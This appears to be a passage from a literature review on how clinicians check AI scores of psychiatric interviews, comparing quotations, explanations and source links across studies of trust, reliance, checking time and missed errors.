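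This experiment is the best evidence that quotations could help a clinician where a rationale would not. People took about 13 seconds less per answer with the paragraphs than with the full article, and there was no sign that they caught fewer errors. But they were somewhat over-cautious with the paragraphs, rejecting about one in six right answers.

The experiment favoured the paragraphs in two ways. First, a search program chose them by matching words, whether or not they supported the AI's answer. Systems that score interviews instead prompt a model for lines that support its score, so their quotations may be more one-sided. Second, many of the errors were easy to spot. For example, if the AI places a Scottish study in Alberta, a paragraph that mentions Scotland reveals the mistake.

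The explanations, by contrast, were at a disadvantage because the AI that wrote them was prompted to justify each answer, whereas Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check it. The AI still sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. People who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to follow it, but a clinician who knows that the same model produced the rationale and the score may be warier.

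The results also depended on the kind of answer. All three groups were about equally accurate on single facts. On lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of the article, people with the full text were more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with the paragraphs, although that difference could be due to chance. An item score combines several facts, so it is closer to a summary than to a single fact.

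### How much effort checking takes

Evidence helps people catch an AI's errors only if they read it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people opened one or more of the linked sources only 22–28% of the time. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' own experiment, the evidence was one click away, on the same screen as the AI's verdict. The 208 participants each judged whether to use the AI's verdict on eight factual claims or to call for more research. Of these participants, 64% opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and only three opened none.

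The task probably explains part of the difference, since the participants had five minutes per claim and little else to do. But software for interview ratings can easily apply the lesson by showing the client's words next to the score, with the surrounding lines one click away, instead of a line number that the clinician has to look up in another window.

People checked the evidence less when they were given a written explanation. Among those who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also received explanations. But people with explanations were not significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence offset the explanations' persuasive effect. The results are consistent with that but can't confirm it, because every group had access to the evidence.

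Highlighting makes checking even faster, but perhaps less careful. *HoT* (2025) reports a test in which people judged language models' answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with and without highlights marking the facts from the question that each answer relied on. With highlights, people took nearly 25% less time but recognised fewer of the wrong answers, only about 55%. They were more likely to accept answers in general. Readers who see that each highlighted fact appears in the question may feel that they have checked the answer, even though the mistake is in the reasoning that connects the facts. The effect may depend on the task, since highlighting did not clearly make people worse at rejecting wrong advice in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues.

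Interview quotations invite the same shortcut, since confirming the client's words is quicker than applying the anchors.

### Lower trust, same behaviour

More detailed evidence can also make people wary without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for researchers who ask a chatbot questions about scientific papers. The system splits each answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the papers. It shows the papers' claims in teal if the answer includes them. Unlike most other tools, it also shows relevant claims that the answer leaves out, which appear in red.

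Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers each edited two language-model drafts of about 300 words. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links from sentences to source passages for the other. The table shows the averages. Reliance is the similarity between the draft and the edited text, where 1 means the person changed nothing.

| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
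| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell significantly, while reliance and confidence did not change measurably. Some participants found the screen cluttered, and over half mentioned lack of time. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". A clinician reviewing ten item scores between appointments would be under similar time pressure.

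The experiment is weaker evidence about reliance than it first appears, because PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers while the researchers measured changes to the draft, which had no annotations. A participant could learn that an answer had left something out and still not know which sentence of the draft to correct. In a traceable assessment, by contrast, the quotation is attached to the score that the clinician accepts or changes.

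The measure also counts edited words without assessing whether the edits improved the draft, and a sound draft needed no edits. The study excluded 12 people for reasons such as rushing, and with the remaining 26 it could have missed a moderate effect. We also don't know whether lower trust was better calibrated, because nobody measured how accurate the answers were for each participant. The result does confirm that a developer can't use a fall in trust as a sign that clinicians are correcting more errors.

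### Showing the evidence against an answer

If quotations chosen to support a score make it look better founded than it is, one remedy is to show the evidence against the score as well. *Evaluative AI*, a 2023 proposal, also drops the recommendation. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), the system presents evidence for and against each possibility and leaves the judgement to the person. For Reported Sadness, a clinician would see the lines that favour a 2 and the lines that favour a 4, including the sister's visit, and then choose the score.

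None of the experiments described here compared that design with quotations for one side only. Warren and colleagues came closest, comparing explanations that justified the AI's verdict with explanations that identified passages agreeing or conflicting with the claim and described how each passage affected the AI's certainty.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation defending the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
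| Explanation citing agreement and conflict | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People who read about conflicting evidence relied on fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts but also fewer of its right ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. The explanations were also clumsy. One listed part of a headline as raising the AI's certainty and another part of the same headline as lowering it, and a participant described some of the explanations as "very contradictory and confused". A plain quotation from the client might work better, but nobody has shown that it does.

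Another approach is to prompt people to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that reflective questions from the AI led people to follow right suggestions more often and wrong ones less often, though they still tended to follow the wrong ones. A rating tool could ask, "Did anything lift her mood this week?" before accepting a 4. Such a question would direct the clinician to the evidence that the anchors depend on, but asking one for every item would take up much of the time that the quotations save.

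### Does expertise protect?

The strongest claim that it does comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department. In one of the study's two main parts, 623 laypeople judged whether moles in photographs were cancerous. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses. Everyone saw 12 images and an AI's prediction for each. Some also received a heat map, similar images or an explanation that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, wrote to fit the prediction.

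Laypeople with the written explanations gained 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, they gained 8.6 and lost 14.6. The explanations therefore increased both the gain and the loss, although most of the loss came from the wrong prediction, as with the medical students. The explanations rarely mentioned features that weren't there, but they described ambiguous ones as signs of cancer. Laypeople could see the mole the whole time, but they couldn't tell that its border was not irregular enough to matter.

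The physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own training. They may have, but they had named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases before they saw the AI's prediction, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not lower their accuracy. To show that physicians resisted the AI's errors, the researchers would have to report how often those who were right at first kept their answer, as Chanda and colleagues did.

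A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task has a similar problem. More students than physicians counted as "deferential", meaning that they got images right only when the AI did. But each person saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong, and the task was hard, so people could easily meet that definition without following the AI.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They gained about eight points more with the prediction alone than with written explanations, but the difference could be due to chance. However, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had read an explanation.

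The other experiments are less reassuring. CORA's users were specialists working in their own field, but they still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. In an exploratory analysis by Khanna and colleagues, explanations of wrong advice lowered the performance of more able, suitably unsure students by 12.4 points, far more than the average, while explanations of right advice raised it by 3.6. Weaker students who were overconfident gained most. People who know a subject well enough to have the right answer seem to have more to lose from misleading citations and explanations, unless they keep to that answer.

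Whether someone catches an error may depend as much on the kind of error as on their expertise. A lay reader can catch a wrong location from one paragraph, while an experienced dermatologist can miss that a passage on the right disease doesn't settle the treatment. In interview ratings, a score one anchor too high is like the treatment error, and harder to catch than an invented quotation or a remark about a relative. Misjudged severity was the main cause of clear errors in the Korean cancer study, so the errors that are hardest to catch from quotations may also be the most common.

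### The interviewer and the outside reviewer

A clinician who conducted the interview and scored it before seeing the model's scores can compare the model's answer with her own, much like the CORA physicians. When she is right and the model is wrong, she also resembles the medical students who started with the right drug. Their results suggest that having a first answer does not, by itself, give much protection against being misled by the model.

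The physicians and students in these experiments formed their first answers from the same text or image that the AI used. An interviewer has more information, because she saw the client's face, heard the pauses and may know the client from earlier appointments. If the model quotes "I'm managing fine" to support a score of 0, she may remember that the client was in tears, which she couldn't have learned from a transcript or citation. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well interviewers resist wrong scores. Her memory will help less if she reviews the ratings weeks later, after many other interviews, and it won't help where she misjudged the client during the interview.

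A supervisor who checks recorded trial interviews, or a colleague who takes over a client, is closer to the participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. Those participants had not read the articles and saw the AI's answer before forming their own. For such a reviewer, quotations can expose an error only if they contain facts that contradict the score, and a rationale without quotations would be of little use for checking it. Unlike most of the participants, a trained reviewer knows the rating anchors. She can also open the full transcript when the quotations are not enough. Irons and colleagues did not test this arrangement because each group had only one kind of information.

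The interviewer can lose some of her advantage if the software shows its score before she enters her own. Xu, Hu and colleagues varied this order. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's prediction came first. With about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of only three or four people, and the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. But asking the interviewer to score first adds little work when she has to rate the interview anyway. An outside reviewer would have to read or watch the whole interview before scoring it.

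## What clinicians say, and how they use source links

Clinicians may like an explanation even if it doesn't help them find more errors. Their opinions still matter, because they may stop using a tool they dislike. In the few mental-health studies, clinicians preferred explanations in ordinary clinical language and wanted to see what the client had said. Much less is known about how they use source links.

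### Seven ways to explain a prediction

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, describe a system that predicts from a PSYCHS interview whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. It gives each person a single label, high-risk or healthy, and does not score the symptoms. The system produces its label and explanation in five steps:

1. Software recognises the interview's standard questions and cuts the transcript into segments, one for each of the 15 types of symptom.
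2. Mistral 7B, a small open model, rewrites each segment as a summary in the third person.
3. BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, labels each summary, and the majority decides the person's label.
4. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words behind it, estimates how strongly each word counted towards "high risk". The software then picks the sentence with the highest average.
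5. Qwen3-4B, another small model, rewrites that sentence and its neighbours as a narrative of up to three sentences. In a separate request, it picks a quotation from the transcript that "clearly illustrates" the symptom.

The quotation itself therefore plays no part in the prediction, because BERT reads only a summary of the conversation it came from.

Twenty-eight experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, rated seven formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

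| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with influential words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Graph of the influence of each symptom | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentences from the summaries | 4.25 |
| One narrative with a quotation | 4.08 |
| Symptom graph and one narrative with a quotation | 4.32 |
| Narratives for several symptoms | 4.21 |

The experts clearly preferred sentences to isolated words. The plain summary sentences, which have no quotations, scored 4.25, so the ratings don't show that the experts valued the quotations. The differences among the four highest-rated formats were not statistically significant.

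Fong and colleagues asked the experts whether they could understand why the system had made its decision, but did not give them wrong predictions to detect or transcripts to check. An automated test found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted the source, but we can't tell from the experts' ratings whether they would have noticed. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people trusted the AI most and missed the most errors when they read its explanation.

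A reader might miss gaps between the sample narrative and the quotation attached to it. The narrative describes intense, unexplained guilt at least once a week. In the quotation, the young person talks about wishing they had "done something different" and says that this "affects little things in life". The quotation gives no frequency, and the wish suggests that the guilt has an explanation. One expert asked for a table with the distress, interference and frequency of each symptom, which would make such gaps easier to see.

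The questionnaire may also have encouraged high ratings. Its introduction described the system as over 90% accurate, called this "very exciting" and invited the experts to become clinical advisers on the paper. About 84% of the transcripts came from people in the high-risk group, so a program that always answered "high-risk" would have been nearly as accurate.

### Five psychologists and a screening tool

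Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists, more than half of the screening team at a Danish online therapy clinic. Each spent up to an hour with a model that predicts which of four treatments a patient needs (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia). The model bases its predictions on questionnaire answers and background facts such as age. The patients in the study were fictional.

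The screen showed the probability of each treatment as a shape that grew wider as the model became less certain. Bar charts below it showed which facts counted for and against the prediction. The psychologists could also look up the patient's individual answers.

The clinicians trusted the model more because they could read the uncertainty from the shapes (though they mixed up the technical terms for it), recognised the questionnaire scores in the explanations, and found the model's reasoning similar to their own. For one patient, whose total scores were all low, the explanation pointed to an answer reporting a phobia, which several clinicians had overlooked. "Oh, didn't see that", one of them said. A good quotation could help a clinician in the same way, by directing her to evidence she has missed.

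Agreement with the model also raised trust. One psychologist trusted it more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both of them could be wrong. That caution was justified, because the model was trained on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists. Some agreement was to be expected, so it is weak evidence that either was right. The psychologists had little else to base their trust on, because the researchers gave them no figures on the model's accuracy.

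Clinicians trusted the model less when it linked a background fact to a treatment without a plausible reason. All five objected that it didn't use what patients had written in their applications. "I wouldn't be comfortable not having the patient's own words", said one. Another described cases where the scores suggest clear depression but the text shows that the clinic should turn the patient down. These clinicians wanted patients' own words, but not necessarily a few lines picked by a model.

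Besides explanations, the five psychologists wanted evidence of the tool's accuracy and a check for suicide risk before they would use it. They were willing to let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it reject patients or make diagnoses. Four of the five already used generative AI privately, so they may have been more open to the tool than other clinicians. Kelly and colleagues recorded opinions and reactions but did not test whether the psychologists followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones.

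### Explanations and other grounds for trust

Studies in other areas of medicine have had mixed results on whether explanations raise clinicians' trust in AI. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured this. Trust rose in five and did not change significantly in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had a moderate or higher risk of bias, and none was about mental health. The search ended in March 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the fluent rationales that language models now write.

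Some of the increases are also only self-reported. In one study, about 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Another study in the review is more informative because it looked at how 41 physicians and pharmacists used explanations of chemotherapy advice. They were more inclined to accept advice that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them recognise wrong advice.

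The same research team earlier identified two habits that could explain this. Clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant, and misused others, for instance by using them only to confirm their first judgement. They could treat quotations in the same way.

A newer review, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025), has a broader scope but does not include much more recent work. It analysed 40 studies of patients, clinicians and the public from a search in March 2024. Influences on trust included understanding the AI, previous experience with AI, age, usefulness and how well the tool fitted into daily work. The two studies classed as mental health were about public attitudes to remote care and a self-help chatbot, not about clinicians checking ratings. Only 15 of the 40 studies defined trust, and no two used the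 same definition, so their results are hard to compare.

In a more recent survey, clinicians rated explainability higher than trustworthiness, with averages of 4.32 and 3.22 on a five-point scale. For *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) had 68 clinicians in Germany each read one of three stories about AI advice in intensive care, emergency triage or cancer treatment.

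The 4.32 probably reflects how much clinicians wanted an explanation, not how well the AI's reasoning was explained. Explainability averaged 4.47 for the intensive-care story, even though that story described an AI whose reasoning was largely hidden. Answers to another question also fit this reading, as clinicians tended to agree that they would put explanation before trust (3.57 to 4.00, depending on the story) and to disagree with the reverse (2.42 to 2.65).

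Explainability scored lowest in the triage story (3.92), where the team had to decide quickly. Clinicians may care less about explanations when short of time, although the stories also differed in other ways. None of the stories involved mental health, the clinicians all came from one course on medical teaching, and answers to the three questions behind each average were not very consistent with one another.

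Clinicians' impressions of accuracy are also only a rough guide. In *Do I Trust the AI*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to judge analyses of clinical cases by several language models. The physicians rated models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but their ratings rose less as the scores got higher. Clinicians may therefore hardly notice differences between high-scoring models.

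### How often clinicians open the source

No published records appear to show how often clinicians open the quotations attached to interview ratings, how long they spend on them or which wrong scores they still accept. The closest records come from software that summarises patient files or drafts notes.

Scout, a system at Duke University's hospitals, answers questions about a patient's record and attaches a citation to every claim. Clicking a citation opens the original note or test result. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users, including 40 in psychiatry and behavioural health, over 11 months. About 60% of users returned in the month after they first tried it. The paper's listed measures include the number of tasks, response times and costs, but not how often users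 opened a citation.

A count of clicks on source links would be useful but easy to misread. A click shows that a clinician opened the source, but not that she judged whether it supported the claim. If a rating tool displays the client's words next to the score, clinicians can read them without clicking, and the log won't record that they did.

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, watched 46 clinicians and medical students, only one of whom worked in psychiatry, use a similar tool. Clicking a sentence in the summary opened the source note at the matching line. Participants rated the tool's usability 86 out of 100 and said they liked being able to check only important or unexpected statements. That saves time, but a wrong score that looks ordinary may go unchecked.

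The links could also mislead. The software compares the meaning of each summary sentence with every sentence in the note and links it to the most similar one. It classes a similarity of 0.70 or more as "verified". But two sentences can score as very similar and still contradict each other, as "she reports suicidal thoughts" and "she denies suicidal thoughts" can. Parambath and colleagues did not measure how long checking took or whether participants found errors. Two of the three researchers work for Abstractive Health, a vendor.

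Other figures on checking come from clinicians' own reports. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. Of these, 56 used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least once a week. They said they checked an average of 70% of drafts line by line. Nearly two-thirds of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care, such as a wrong dose or a missing diagnosis.

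Users who trusted the AI more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may have made them less careful, or they may have had good experiences with simple letters that needed less checking. The true share of checked drafts could be lower than 70%, since people can misreport their behaviour, as physicians did in the antidepressant study by Kleinerman and colleagues.

### How long checking takes

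The best evidence that staff can check their work and still save time comes from *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinical staff complete tasks from patient records, half with Scout and half without. When they used Scout, they also had to verify their work. A task took about 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without, and senior physicians who didn't know which answers staff had produced with Scout found those answers no worse in quality.

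Two of the 20 worked on a behavioural-health task. The institute that built Scout ran the trial and did not time checking separately. Facts in a record are probably quicker to verify than a severity score.

In another test, physicians answered questions about patient records with and without AI summaries. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports that all of them said they were likely to use the summaries and 87.5% expected to work faster with them, but the measured difference in time was not statistically significant. Some ignored the summaries altogether after noticing what seemed to be small mistakes.

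Social workers' experience may be closer to that of a clinician with an interview transcript. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils about AI transcription tools (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). Parker, who works at the institute, reports in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that some spent a few minutes checking the output and others spent hours. Nobody had established how much checking was enough.

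We can only roughly estimate how long checking interview ratings would take. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study needed 33 seconds per correct judgement when they had three relevant paragraphs. At that pace, checking ten MADRS items would take five and a half minutes, but applying the scale's anchors would probably take longer than checking facts in a news article.

Reading the whole transcript takes far longer. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the original medical texts and spent about eight seconds per source sentence. At that rate, a 40-minute interview with perhaps 400 sentences would take 53 minutes. Conversation is easier to read than medical text, so it may take less time, but few clinicians could read a full transcript for every client.

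### Which errors survive

Studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, could show which errors clinicians miss. But *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* found only six studies of the scribes' effects in practice, and these rarely examined transcription errors or invented content.

Human review removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of such tools in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made with speech recognition. It also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, and warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice.

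Someone who was present can fill some of these gaps. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewed 248 drafts and added a median of 50 words per draft and deleted a median of zero. They may have added facts that nobody had said aloud, such as examination findings. The few deletions could mean that the drafts contained little that was false, or that the doctors left false statements in.

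*CARE* suggests that software can help find omissions by pointing out source sentences that a summary may have wrongly left out. Together, the clinicians and the software covered 79.0% of the important omissions, compared with 50.4% for the clinicians alone. Most of the gain came from the software's own suggestions, but only 17.7% of those were correct, so clinicians had to read many irrelevant sentences. A rating tool could similarly point out lines that count against a score, but it would need to be more selective to save time.

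Even with the software's help, the three clinicians deleted or rewrote only 56% of the invented sentences. All three were among the researchers, so they knew what they were looking for, but three people are too few to predict how other clinicians would do.

Clinicians can report only the errors they notice. The social workers told the institute that they had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist quoted in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study from South Korea, called ChatGPT's medical errors "often noticeable". Neither account shows how many errors went unnoticed. To find out, researchers would have to compare a sample of approved ratings with the recordings.

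Clinicians' edits can make that comparison harder. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* describes changes to drafts from 200 consultations. Clinicians corrected facts and also replaced patients' expressions with medical terms. If a clinician changes "I've been living on toast" to "reduced appetite", the next reader can no longer tell that the client might have been short of money. A rating tool should therefore keep the client's words even when the clinician rewrites the rationale.
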